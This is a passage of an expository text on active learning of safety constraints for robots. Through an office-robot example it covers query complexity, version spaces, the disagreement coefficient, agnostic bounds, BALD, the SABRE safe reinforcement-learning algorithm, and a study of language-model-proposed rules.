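*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) reports in its history of the problem that some learner achieves this for every class of finite VC dimension, and that in general no learner can do better. For half-planes, with an allowed error of 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives (3 + 3)/0.01, or 600 examples before the constant factor. The formula assumes realisability.

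Classes with the same VC dimension can take very different numbers of questions to learn. A minimum distance has a VC dimension of 1, and the robot can find it by halving the range of possible distances with each question. For some other classes with a VC dimension of 1, the robot has to ask about nearly every case.

### Angluin's query model

The usual framework for counting questions comes from *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true one, and an oracle answers certain kinds of question about it, including membership queries and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a candidate, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a case on which the proposal and the truth differ. For example, the office robot might propose "stay at least 80 cm away" and be told that 70 cm is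 also fine. The oracle may pick any counterexample, so a method has to work even with the least helpful one.

Few people could answer an equivalence query reliably, since they would have to check an entire rule in their heads. Angluin suggests testing the proposed rule on random labelled cases instead and accepting it if it gets them all right. A rule that is wrong about at least 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 such tests. The number of tests needed grows as 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the smallest error rate the tests must detect, so checking a rule this way can take far more questions than finding it.

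### One unsafe cell among many

Suppose the robot divides the office floor into 100 cells and knows that exactly one of them is unsafe, perhaps because of a loose tile. It may ask about one cell at a time. In Angluin's argument, the respondent has not decided which cell is unsafe and answers "safe" as long as at least two cells could still be the unsafe one. These answers are consistent with the loose tile being in any cell the robot has not asked about, so the robot cannot be sure until it has asked 99 questions. With *N* cells it needs *N* − 1 questions in the worst case. If the tile is equally likely to be in any cell, it needs about half as many on average.

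Halving fails here because an answer of "safe" eliminates only one of the 100 candidates. Equivalence queries limited to single cells are no better, since a "no" to "is it cell 37?" also eliminates only one.

Broader questions can restore the advantage. If the robot may ask whether the whole left half of the floor is safe, each answer removes half the cells, and seven answers find the tile. Angluin also shows that about log₂ *N* equivalence queries suffice for any list of *N* candidates if the learner may propose sets that are not on the list. The learner proposes the set of cases that most of the remaining candidates include, so any counterexample rules out at least half of them. On the office floor, each cell is safe under most candidates, so the robot proposes that the whole floor is safe, and the counterexample is the loose tile. Both methods need a respondent who knows about large parts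 of the floor, and someone who knew that much could have pointed to the tile directly.

A learner that only has to keep its average error low can avoid the search. If people rarely step on the tile, a rule that permits the whole floor has a small error, and if they step on it often, the tile soon turns up in random examples. Angluin shows that for one hidden case among 2ⁿ, the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to *n*, for a fixed error *ε* and confidence. This is less reassuring for a safety limit, because *ε* measures how often the rule is wrong, not how much harm a mistake does. Even if a robot is wrong about only one spot in a thousand, that spot may be the top of the stairs, where a mistake could cause a fall.

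Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded this branch of learning theory, had a stricter requirement that suits safety better. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) returns to it. The learner sees only positive (here, safe) examples and may ask membership queries. With high probability, its final rule must not permit any unsafe case, though it may forbid up to a fraction *ε* of the safe ones. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no fixed number of examples and queries is enough even for a class with a VC dimension of 1, in which there are infinitely many cases and either all of them or all but one are safe.

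### Straight boundaries

A hidden tile is an extreme case, since it can't be inferred from its neighbours. But the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta showed that a straight boundary can be just as hard to learn if the learner may ask only about cases from a given collection, which learning theorists call a pool. For the robot, the pool could be a log of past passes, which has the advantage that every question is about something that really happened.

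Suppose passes are unsafe when they are too fast for their distance, with a sloping line as the boundary. The robot has usually slowed down near people, so its recorded passes lie on the chart along a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. A straight line can run just below any one point on such a curve and above all the others. Any of the *N* recorded passes could then be the only unsafe one, so the robot may have to ask about almost all of them. Wang and Dughmi use the same geometry to show that learning a half-plane from a pool takes on the order of 1/*ε* labels, which is no better than using random examples. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) recounts another of Dasgupta's examples, a simple distribution of cases in three dimensions on which no active learner does significantly better than a passive one.

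The difficulty disappears if the robot can make up its own cases. It can fix the distance at 1 metre and ask about different speeds. If a standstill is safe and 3 metres per second is not, nine answers locate the boundary at that distance to within 1 cm per second. Nine more locate it at another distance, and the two points determine the line. Small errors in the points grow if the robot extends the line far beyond them, so it should choose distances near the ends of the range that matters. Wang and Dughmi report that, in general, learning a half-plane takes order log(1/*ε*) questions when the learner may ask about any point.

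The number of questions a learner with a pool needs depends on how many cases could each be a lone exception. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang measured this in 2015 with the star number. It is the size of the largest set of cases in which each verdict can be reversed alone, meaning that for each case some candidate rule disagrees with a single base rule on that case and on no other in the set. The star number is 2 for a minimum distance, because only the closest recorded pass on each side of the boundary can change its verdict alone. It is infinite for half-planes. For infinite classes, a learner with a pool can manage with order log(1/*ε*) questions if the star number is finite, and otherwise needs at least order 1/*ε* in the worst case. No one has found an equally complete criterion for learners that may invent cases, though Wang and Dughmi have conjectured one.

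But invented cases can be meaningless. Angluin gives the example of a medical expert who classifies X-rays of possible tumours. To ask about particular features, the learner would have to produce a convincing artificial X-ray with exactly those features, and a question in more general terms might be easier. Sometimes no suitable case exists even in principle. If the robot describes situations by yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is open and whether it is carrying something, it cannot ask about a door that is 40% open. Hanneke and colleagues prove that under Valiant's requirement a learner can find half-spaces (half-planes in any number of dimensions) when the features are continuous, but not when they are all yes-or-no. A weighted sum of yes-or-no features can forbid exactly one combination and permit the rest. With 20 features, the learner may have to search about a million combinations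 for the forbidden one, as in the search for a single tile.

A large enough pool of recorded cases can sometimes replace invented ones. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves that a learner with a pool needs nearly as few answers for half-spaces as one that can invent cases, if recorded cases can turn up anywhere and do not concentrate on any one line (or, in more dimensions, on any flat surface). When the learner wants to ask about an invented case, it waits for a real one close enough to give the same answer, which may take a long time. In three or more dimensions, Sharma constructs, for any number of recorded cases a designer budgets for, a distribution that meets these conditions and still forces the learner to ask order 1/*ε* questions.

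Questions also help a learner that sees only safe cases. If the safe cases form a half-plane, then without questions the learner could permit only the convex hull of the cases it has seen. When the hull has many corners, each new safe case may fall outside it, and no fixed number of demonstrations guarantees that the hull covers most of the safe cases. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about points outside the hull. At each corner of the hull, their method extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around the hull. It then asks whether the triangle's three corners are safe. If they are, everything inside the triangle is safe too, because a half-plane is convex.

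At least one of these triangles must pass the test. A line parallel to the true boundary, moved towards the hull, first touches it at a corner. The edges from that corner lead away from the boundary, and with a suitable third line they form a triangle that stays on the safe side. A triangle is also simple enough that roughly 1/*ε* safe passes ensure it covers all but a fraction *ε* of the safe cases. The method asks at most three questions for each corner of the hull, and in a more elaborate version the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*. The robot still has to watch people, because questions alone would not show which part of the chart they use.

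### The first unsafe case

Halving needs a known safe case and a known unsafe one to start from. The robot looking for a minimum distance has both, because 2 metres is clearly safe and a collision is clearly unsafe. With many other limits, the learner starts with plenty of safe cases but no unsafe ones, and finding the first unsafe case can take more questions than tracing the boundary afterwards.

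Suppose a cable crosses a 20-metre corridor and a robot must not stop on a strip 20 cm wide around it. The robot knows the strip's width but not its position. If it asks about a spot every 20 cm, it may need 100 questions to find the strip. Five more questions then locate one end to within 1 cm, and the known width gives the other. The strip is an interval, and Wang and Dughmi point out that intervals remain hard to learn even when the learner may ask about any point, because an interval can be arbitrarily short.

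Straight boundaries have a similar problem when few of the recorded cases are unsafe. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) explains that if cases are spread over a sphere and a random half-space makes a fraction *p* of them unsafe, the first *r* questions will find only *pr* unsafe cases on average, however the learner chooses them. When *p* is 1%, 50 questions find an average of 0.5 unsafe cases, so there is at least a 50% chance that all 50 answers are "safe". After 50 such answers, the learner has little information about which direction the boundary lies in.

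A single demonstration can greatly shorten the search. Suppose someone walks down the middle of the corridor, steps aside somewhere between 12 and 13 metres along, and then returns to the middle. If the person had no other reason for the detour, the strip lies within that metre. The robot then needs at most five questions to find a point in the strip and five more to locate its end, for a total of ten instead of 105. The method of Chou and colleagues narrows the search in a similar way on a grid. If someone avoided a shorter route that runs through ten cells whose status is unknown, at most nine answers will identify an unsafe cell.

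The many questions needed to find the first unsafe case also explain an apparent contradiction in the theory. Hanneke (2012), in *Activized Learning*, proves that when the labels contain no errors and the class has finite VC dimension, any passive learner can be converted into an active one that needs fewer labels once the required precision is high enough. This holds for every nontrivial constraint and every distribution of cases, including those in the hard examples. For one particular cable, the 100 questions are asked only once, and they become negligible beside the growing number of random examples as the required precision increases. The worst-case results instead allow the unsafe strip to be as small as the error the designer will tolerate, so the number of questions needed to find it also keeps growing.

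### When no candidate is right

All of these counts assume realisability, meaning that the true limit is one of the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the true limit is 60 cm when the robot passes in front of someone and 90 cm when it passes behind, where people cannot see it coming. Each of the robot's hypotheses, however, is a single distance for both cases. The robot asks its eight questions, and the respondent happens to picture the pass alternately in front and behind. The answers are yes at 100 cm, no at 50, yes at 75, no at 62.5, yes at 68.8, no at 65.6, yes at 67.2 and no at 66.4. Every answer is correct for the pass the respondent pictured, but the robot concludes that *t* is about 67 cm and will then pass behind people 23 cm too close.

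The answers don't reveal the mistake, because each new question concerns a distance the robot has not yet classified, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Random checks would reveal it. If the robot misjudges 10% of passes, a random sample of 29 labelled passes has a 95% chance of including at least one it gets wrong. A designer who is unsure of the hypothesis class therefore has reason to use some questions on cases the robot has already classified.

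Theorists call learning without realisability agnostic. Since every candidate may be wrong, the learner aims for an error at most *ε* above that of the best candidate. In the worst case, the number of random examples rises to order (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*², which for half-planes and the earlier figures is 60,000 instead of 600. Ben-David and colleagues study respondents who always give the same verdict on the same case but follow a rule outside the class. Order 1/*ε*² examples may still be necessary if two candidates can differ on an unlimited number of cases, as with distances on a continuous scale. If any two candidates differ on at most *K* cases, the number grows only as *K*^(1/3)/*ε*, apart from logarithmic factors, for a fixed VC dimension and confidence. With two candidates, a learner that can ask questions needs at most *K* of them, because it can ask about every case on which the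 candidates differ.

Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that choosing which cases to ask about does not generally remove the 1/*ε*² in agnostic learning. This is because telling a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + *ε* from one with probability ½ − *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² tosses, and a learner can face the same problem when the answers to similar questions are almost evenly split.

Let *β* be the error of the best candidate. A learner given random examples needs a number whose leading term is of order *β*(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*². In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that if the learner chooses its questions, the leading term is smaller by a factor proportional to *β*, so it is of order *β*²(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*². No learner can improve on that term by more than a constant factor. Earlier general bounds guaranteed a saving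 only for some classes because this term included an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly the set of doubtful cases shrinks as learning proceeds. The new bound applies to all classes.

Suppose the candidates are half-planes, the best one is wrong on 5% of cases, and *ε* is 1%. The leading terms are then 3,000 random examples and 150 questions, before constant factors. The saving is a factor of about 20, far less than the halving robot's exponential saving, and it shrinks as the best candidate gets worse. The theorem also concerns only the leading term, which dominates when *ε* is small compared with *β*. At an *ε* of 1%, the remaining terms could easily exceed 150. They can be substantial for classes like the hidden tile. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* proves that agnostic learning of a single hidden case takes at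 least order 1/*ε* queries, even when the learner may ask some richer kinds of question.

Even a perfect agnostic learner can only find the best candidate in its hypothesis class, and here that candidate is wrong about one pass in 20. More questions of the same kind would not help the office robot, because no single distance is right both in front of people and behind them. If its designer includes in each case whether the robot passes in front or behind, the hypothesis class contains the true limit again. Then 16 correct answers, eight for each side, determine both distances to within 1 cm.

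## Choosing questions by what the answers could rule out

When a limit is a single distance, the robot can simply ask about the middle of the range. A limit that combines distance and speed has no obvious middle, and a question that looks sensible may rule out almost nothing. The robot can choose better questions by first working out which candidate constraints each answer would eliminate.

### Version space and region of disagreement

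Let *ℋ* be the hypothesis class and *D* the set of cases labelled so far, each consisting of a case *x* and its verdict *y*. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with every answer:

*V*(*D*) = {*h* ∈ *ℋ* : *h*(*x*) = *y* for every (*x*, *y*) in *D*}.

The region of disagreement is the set of cases on which at least two of those candidates give different verdicts:

DIS(*V*) = {*x* : *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*) for some *h*₁, *h*₂ ∈ *V*}.

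Outside this region, all the remaining candidate constraints agree. If the true constraint is one of them, the robot can determine the answer without asking.

Suppose a pass is safe only if the distance is at least *t* and the speed is at most *v*. The robot starts with four possible values of *t* (40, 60, 80 and 100 cm) and four of *v* (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second), which makes 16 candidate pairs. The table shows how many candidates permit each kind of pass.

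| Distance | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 80 cm | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 60 cm | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 cm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All 16 candidates permit a slow pass at 100 cm, so asking about it is pointless. The candidates disagree about the other 15 passes, but some of these are much better questions than others. Only one candidate permits a pass at 40 cm and 2 metres per second, so a "no" would leave 15 candidates. Eight permit a pass at 100 cm and 1.5 metres per second, so either answer would rule out half.

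Suppose the true limit is 80 cm and 1 metre per second. The robot asks about 100 cm at 1.5 metres per second, and the answer is no. Every candidate accepts a distance of 100 cm, so 1.5 metres per second must be too fast, and *v* is 0.5 or 1. Eight candidates and seven doubtful passes remain. The robot next asks about 60 cm at 0.5 metres per second, which four of the eight permit. Another no means that *t* is 80 or 100, leaving four candidates and three doubtful passes. The robot then asks about 80 cm at 0.5 metres per second, and the answer is yes, so *t* is 80. The two remaining candidates differ only on whether 1 metre per second is acceptable, and a fourth question would settle that.

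The robot could have used its third question to ask about 80 cm at 1 metre per second instead. Only one of the four candidates permits that pass, so a yes would have ended the search, but a no would have eliminated only that candidate because the robot could not have told whether the distance or the speed was the problem. If the four candidates were equally likely, starting with this question would take an average of 2.25 questions from that point, compared with two if each question halved the candidates.

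The robot can act before it gets the last answer. Under the cautious default, it may do anything that all the remaining candidates permit, so after three answers it can pass at 80 cm or more if it keeps to 0.5 metres per second.

### Asking anywhere in the region

The simplest selection rule is to ask about any case in the region of disagreement. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner call this selective sampling in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994). The learner draws unlabelled cases at random, discards those on which the surviving candidates agree, and asks about the rest. This saves effort when cases are easy to get but verdicts are not, as with a long log of recorded passes and a busy respondent.

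The size of the region also limits how wrong the learner can be. If 2% of passes fall in the region, every surviving candidate is wrong about at most 2% of passes, provided the true constraint is in the hypothesis class.

With 16 candidates, the robot can find the region by checking each one. A neural network has far too many possible settings for that. One shortcut is to train a single network and ask about the cases where its output is neither clearly yes nor clearly no. Cohn and colleagues tried this on a problem in which the positive cases lay inside two separate triangles. In one run, the first random sample missed the triangle on the right. The network's output there was clearly no, and after ten rounds the questions were still concentrated on the left. Choosing good questions requires finding where the networks that fit the data differ, and the shortcut measures only how uncertain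 one network's output is. A robot using it could trace the edge of one unsafe area very precisely and never find another.

Their own method trains two networks on the same answers. One labels as few other cases positive as it can, the other as many as it can, and the learner asks about cases on which the two disagree. On the triangles, this did better than both random examples and the shortcut. The gains were smaller on a more practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power system is safe from overload. With 500 random examples and 300 chosen ones, the error was 5.17%, against 5.47% with 800 random ones. With 2,000 chosen examples after the first 500, it was 4.21% instead of 4.82%. The learner chose these examples in a single round, though, and the method works better with many small rounds.

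Cohn and colleagues also warn that with complicated constraints or many inputs, nearly every case may stay in the region until the learner has almost finished. The rule then discards very little and is hardly better than asking at random.

### The disagreement coefficient

The disagreement coefficient measures how far a problem suffers from this. Take the distance between two candidates to be the probability that they disagree about a random case, and let *B*(*h*\*, *r*) be all the candidates within distance *r* of the true constraint *h*\*. The coefficient is

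*θ* = sup over *r* > 0 of P(*x* ∈ DIS(*B*(*h*\*, *r*))) / *r*.

Hanneke proposed the disagreement coefficient in 2007 and describes it informally as the rate at which the region of disagreement shrinks relative to the distance from the truth. For a minimum distance, the coefficient is 2. Candidates within *r* of the truth misjudge at most a fraction *r* of passes, and they can be too high or too low, so the doubtful passes make up at most 2*r*. For a loose tile hidden in one of 100 equally common floor cells, any two candidates disagree on just two cells, so every candidate is within 0.02 of the truth. Together, though, the candidates leave the whole floor in doubt, so the coefficient is 1/0.02, or 50.

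A small coefficient keeps down the number of questions needed at each step. Suppose the region currently contains a fraction *p* of cases. To halve it, the learner only has to eliminate the candidates with an error above *p*/(2*θ*), because the rest can disagree on at most *θ* × *p*/(2*θ*), or *p*/2. All of a surviving candidate's errors lie inside the region, so each candidate to be eliminated is wrong about more than one in 2*θ* of the cases the learner asks about. Eliminating these candidates takes a number of questions roughly proportional to *θ* and the VC dimension, however small *p* has become. Each halving therefore takes about the same number of questions, and reaching an error of *ε* takes about log₂(1/*ε*) halvings. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, use the coefficient in this way to show that a constant *θ* allows an exponential improvement over passive learning.

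A learner that picks questions at random from the region can still waste some of them. The office robot would waste one by asking about 40 cm at 2 metres per second. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) describes a problem on which every learner that chooses uniformly from the region performs poorly. Other rules therefore try to pick the best question in the region.

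### Asking near the current boundary

Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, based their rule on halving the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with the answers so far. They show that, for any number of questions, a learner that halves this space every time minimizes its worst-case expected size. There may be no available question that splits it exactly in half, but Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved that choosing the most even split at each step needs approximately as few answers as the best strategy.

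Measuring the two halves is impractical for most hypothesis classes. Tong and Koller instead use a support vector machine, which separates the labelled cases with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Each possible boundary corresponds to a point on a sphere, and each answer cuts off part of the sphere, leaving the version space. The boundary with the widest gap is the centre of the largest ball that fits between the cuts, so it often lies near the middle of the version space. A case close to this boundary produces a cut near that centre, so either answer removes roughly half of the version space. The learner therefore asks about the case nearest its current boundary.

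This mathematical argument supports asking people about cases near the learner's current boundary, which may be far from the true one. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval* (Tong and Chang, 2001) used the rule to work out which pictures a user was looking for. Because the rule can be unstable at the start, the system first asked about twenty random pictures, then in each later round about the twenty nearest the boundary. The rule can also miss a second unsafe area, as the single network did, because it relies on one estimate of the boundary.

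### Asking where the candidates disagree most

A version space has no room for doubt about the answers. Each candidate is either in or out, and each predicts a definite yes or no. A Bayesian learner instead gives every candidate a probability, called its posterior probability once the answers are in, and a candidate may predict that the respondent will say yes 70% of the time. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a rule for such learners, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It selects the case *x* with the highest value of

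H[*y* | *x*, *D*] − E_*θ*[H[*y* | *x*, *θ*]].

Here *θ* is a candidate's parameters, not the disagreement coefficient. H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the learner's overall uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the true candidate were known. In practice, a learner can sample candidates from the posterior and look for a case where those candidates make confident but conflicting predictions.

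Suppose the robot gives a yes a probability of 50% for each of two passes. For a pass at 70 cm, half the candidates predict a certain yes and half a certain no, so the score is 1 − 0, or 1 bit. For a pass at 60 cm, every candidate gives a yes a 50% probability because people waver at that distance. The score is 1 − 1, or 0, because the answer would not favour any candidate over another. A rule based only on overall uncertainty would rate the two questions equally and could keep choosing the 60 cm question indefinitely. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such rules got stuck near the boundary. The score falls between these extremes, at about 0.53 bits, if half the candidates give a yes a 90% probability and the other half give it 10%.

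When the answers contain no errors and all candidates are equally likely, BALD picks the question that splits the version space most evenly. In the office table, asking about 100 cm at 1.5 metres per second scores 1 bit, while asking about 40 cm at 2 metres per second scores only 0.34. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) evaluates both BALD and the nearest-boundary rule on moral preferences.

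BALD favours questions whose answers give information about the candidates, whether or not the learner will use it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises it for ignoring which cases the learner will have to predict. If the office robot cannot go faster than 1 metre per second, a verdict on a pass at 2 metres per second is useless to it, even if the answer would eliminate half its candidates.

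### SABRE

A robot that is still learning its task has to seek out the cases it is unsure about while staying safe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm designed for this situation. In the paper's example, a robot learning to vacuum a house should not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or suck up its owner's possessions, even during training.

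The robot works in episodes of *H* steps and chooses among *A* actions at each step. A safety function *f* labels every combination of state and action safe or unsafe. The version space contains the candidate functions that agree with all the answers in *D*, and a state is doubtful if two of them disagree about any action there. The robot may follow only the policies in

Π(*D*) = ⋂ Π_safe(*f*), taken over every *f* in *V*(*D*).

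Π_safe(*f*) contains the policies that would be safe if *f* were the true function, plus a fallback policy the designer knows is safe, such as standing still. The robot therefore follows a policy only if it is safe under every remaining candidate.

Bennett and colleagues found two faults with the obvious approach, in which the robot practises vacuuming under this restriction, uses the fallback whenever it reaches a doubtful state, and asks about that state later. The robot would learn about safety only by accident, so it might take a very long time to settle the cases that matter. Its behaviour also keeps changing as it learns to vacuum, so the usual theory gives no limit on how many questions it will ask.

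SABRE ignores the vacuuming at first. It fixes the set of policies currently known to be safe and gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step in a doubtful state and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds a policy in that set that maximizes this reward. The robot follows the policy for a batch of episodes and records the states it visits. Between episodes, it asks the respondent about each doubtful action in those states, and the answers shrink the version space. After several batches, SABRE enlarges the set of safe policies and starts another round.

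The robot can ask about an action without trying it. It can stop at the top of the stairs, record the view, and ask afterwards whether rolling forward would have been safe. If it asks about a doorway and learns that going through is safe, it can do so in the next round to look for doubtful states in the next room. SABRE runs *H* rounds because each one settles roughly one more step of what a safe policy might do. After these rounds, it uses the final set of safe policies to train the robot to vacuum.

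Some states will remain doubtful, and Bennett and colleagues prove a limit on how many points the robot can lose as a result. Let *U* be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a doubtful state during an episode. If an episode has *H* steps and the robot earns at most 1 point per step, confining it to policies it knows to be safe reduces its score by at most *HU* points. With 100 steps and a *U* of 0.1%, it loses at most 0.1 of a possible 100 points.

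Let *ε* be the total reward the designer is willing to lose. Leaving out logarithmic factors other than log(1/*ε*), the number of answers SABRE needs is at most of order

*A* *H*² log(1/*ε*) *d*_Π *d*_θ² *d*_VC.

Here *d*_VC is the VC dimension of the candidate safety functions, *d*_θ is an upper limit on the disagreement coefficient under any safe policy, and *d*_Π is roughly the number of policies needed to cover everywhere that safe policies can go. The corresponding bound on episodes grows at least as fast as *H*⁴/*ε*, and faster if the underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm is slow. Cutting *ε* from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles log(1/*ε*) but multiplies *H*⁴/*ε* by ten. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies *H*² by four and *H*⁴ by 16. These are upper bounds on what SABRE needs, so a better analysis might show fewer episodes are enough. But the difference suits a household robot,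 which can practise for many more episodes than its owner will answer questions.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulation with four actions and five steps per episode, using five runs of 7,000 episodes each. The algorithm could learn the safety rule slowly on a route that earned a high reward, or quickly on one that lost reward. It spent most of the training on the route that lost reward and switched to a near-optimal policy towards the end. It took no unsafe actions and used labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels per run if the pairs are the 35,000 actions taken, or 280 if they include all four actions available at each step. A standard algorithm with no safety restriction ended with a similar reward but took many unsafe actions during training.

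### What the guarantee takes for granted

SABRE guarantees with certainty that the robot will take no unsafe actions, but only under conditions that the simulation met by design. One is realisability, which means that the true safety limit must be among the candidate functions. Suppose the candidates depend only on the robot's distance from stairs and cords, but the true limit also forbids wet floors. In an open hallway with a wet floor, every candidate classifies driving as safe. The hallway is therefore outside the region of disagreement, and the robot drives through it without asking. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on realisability a major limitation.

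The answers must also be correct. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) points out that Cohn and colleagues' rule can discard a candidate after a single contrary label only because it assumes that some candidate makes no errors. In the office example, suppose the respondent mistakenly says yes to the second question, about 60 cm at 0.5 metres per second. The robot then permanently removes the true limit of 80 cm from the version space. It next asks about 40 cm at the same speed, then 60 cm at 1 metre per second, and gets a correct no each time. It concludes that the limit is 60 cm and 0.5 metres per second. Both numbers are wrong because of the false yes, which none of the later answers contradicted.

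A robot vacuum cleaner can safely stand still as a fallback, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. Bennett and colleagues suggest that in other settings the robot might end the episode early or hand control to an expert. The fallback must have a safe action available in every state the robot reaches, so the respondent has to reject any action that leads to a state without one. If an owner approves a fast approach to the stairs because the robot has not fallen yet, it may have no safe action a moment later.

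SABRE asks only about states the robot has observed. When states are camera images, the robot has no list of all possible images, and this rule means the respondent never has to judge invented ones that may make no sense. However, the robot must reach a state before it can ask about it. A state that occurs once in 10,000 episodes may never come up during training. If the robot meets it later, it uses the fallback, which loses reward but keeps the robot safe.

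### Yes-or-no answers and numbers

Many earlier methods for learning safely rely on numerical feedback, such as a score that is positive for safe cases and negative for unsafe ones. Bennett and colleagues chose yes-or-no answers because people find them more natural to give, but these answers leave more cases in doubt. In their example, safe cases cluster at one end of a line and unsafe ones at the other. If the learner has only yes-or-no labels, the boundary could be anywhere in the gap, so every case there is doubtful. If it has scores and knows that they follow a straight line on average, it can estimate where they cross zero. Only a narrow strip around that point remains doubtful, even when the scores contain random errors and the yes-or-no labels do not.

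In the office, a respondent might give a pass at 150 cm a score of 3 and one at 120 cm a score of 2. If the score keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero, which marks the limit, at 60 cm. Two answers about comfortable passes are then enough to locate the limit, whereas two yes answers would show only that *t* is at most 120 cm. But if the person's scores drop sharply below a metre, the straight-line assumption fails. Their limit would be well above 60 cm, and the robot would pass too close.

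### When the candidates are wrong

Asking only about cases where the candidates disagree can never rule out all of them, because any answer will match at least one. This is a problem when every candidate is wrong, as when the office robot looked for a single distance that would work both in front of people and behind them. Only an answer about a case where all the candidates agree, such as one of the random checks described earlier, can rule them all out.

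Feedback that the learner did not choose can provide the same kind of check. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), a person corrects the direction of a robot's movement, and each correction rules out some of the possible constraints. The method can detect when learning has failed because the initial set of candidates did not include the true constraint.

A designer who cannot list suitable candidate rules might ask a language model to propose them. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) tested this in a game where the learner must find a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 100, such as "multiples of 4". The learner can ask whether particular numbers fit the rule. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote candidate rules as short programs, and the learner discarded any that contradicted an answer. When too few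 distinct candidates were left, the model proposed more.

Chari and Pattanaik compared three ways of choosing the next number. The first maximised the expected information gain, which BALD calculates. The second, the positive test strategy, picked a number that the leading candidate included, a habit psychologists have observed in people. The third picked at random. The researchers counted how many questions, up to a maximum of 50, each learner needed before it gave its leading candidate a probability of at least 95%.

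Choosing questions by information gain took more questions than choosing them at random on all four easy rules. For multiples of 4, information gain took seven questions, positive tests four and random choice two. On the four medium rules, information gain was always faster than positive tests and never slower than random choice. For "multiples of 3 or 7", information gain took eight questions and random choice took 13, while positive tests had not settled on a rule after 50. Of the four hard rules, information gain settled on two, random choice on one and positive tests on none. The study reports only one count for each rule and method, so small differences mean little.

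Chari and Pattanaik attribute the poor results on easy rules to the difficulty of generating new candidates. A question that splits the current candidates well also eliminates many of them, and the language model then has to propose replacements that fit an odd-looking set of answers. Many of its proposals were invalid or too specific. Positive tests kept the answers closer to patterns for which the model could propose sensible rules.

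In one run where the hidden rule was "multiples of 4", the learner initially ranked that rule highest. It then asked about 64 and 32, and after a yes to each, the probability it gave to "powers of 2" rose to almost 1. The probability stayed there for three rounds, until a yes to 36 ruled out "powers of 2". The learner's weighting probably contributed to this mistake because it favours rules that cover fewer numbers. The range contains 26 multiples of 4 and seven powers of 2, so each yes that fits both rules can multiply the odds on "powers of 2" by about 3.7. That weighting makes sense if the examples are drawn at random from the hidden set, but here the learner had picked 64 and 32 itself. Both rules predicted a yes for each number, so the answers gave no evidence for one rule over the other. Similarly, 95% confidence in a candidate safety limit would mean only that it had scored better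 than the other candidates proposed.

Chari and Pattanaik suggest starting with positive tests and switching to information gain when progress stalls, but they have not tested this. They doubt that any way of choosing questions can make up for a language model that almost never proposes the right rule; none of the three methods settled on the rule "one less than a prime".

If a robot used positive tests to learn a safety limit, the errors it could find would depend on which verdict counted as positive. If "safe" were positive, it would ask only about passes that its leading rule permits, so it could discover that the rule was too lax but not that it was too strict. If "unsafe" were positive, it would ask only about passes that the rule forbids, so it could keep permitting a dangerous pass without ever asking about it.

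## Asking only what the task needs

Eight correct answers locate the office limit to within 1 cm, but few errands need that much precision. If the only tight spot on the way to the printer leaves 110 cm between the robot and someone's chair, the robot only has to ask whether 110 cm is acceptable. Seven more questions would take up somebody's time without changing the route.

### Questions that cannot change the plan

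Zhang and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper how a robot can work out which questions matter before it asks any. In their light-switch example, the unknown features are the carpet, three boxes and two closed doors. The researchers reject asking about every feature as "unbearably tedious" for the user.

Their method instead finds the plans that are best under different combinations of permissions, called dominating policies. The relevant unknown features are the ones these policies change, because an answer about any other feature cannot affect what the robot does.

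The search first finds the best plan if everything were allowed. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves the first box and opens a door, so those two are relevant as well. The method keeps locking combinations of the features found so far until no new ones turn up. It ends with four: the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot doesn't need to ask about the third box or the other door, because none of these best plans affects them.

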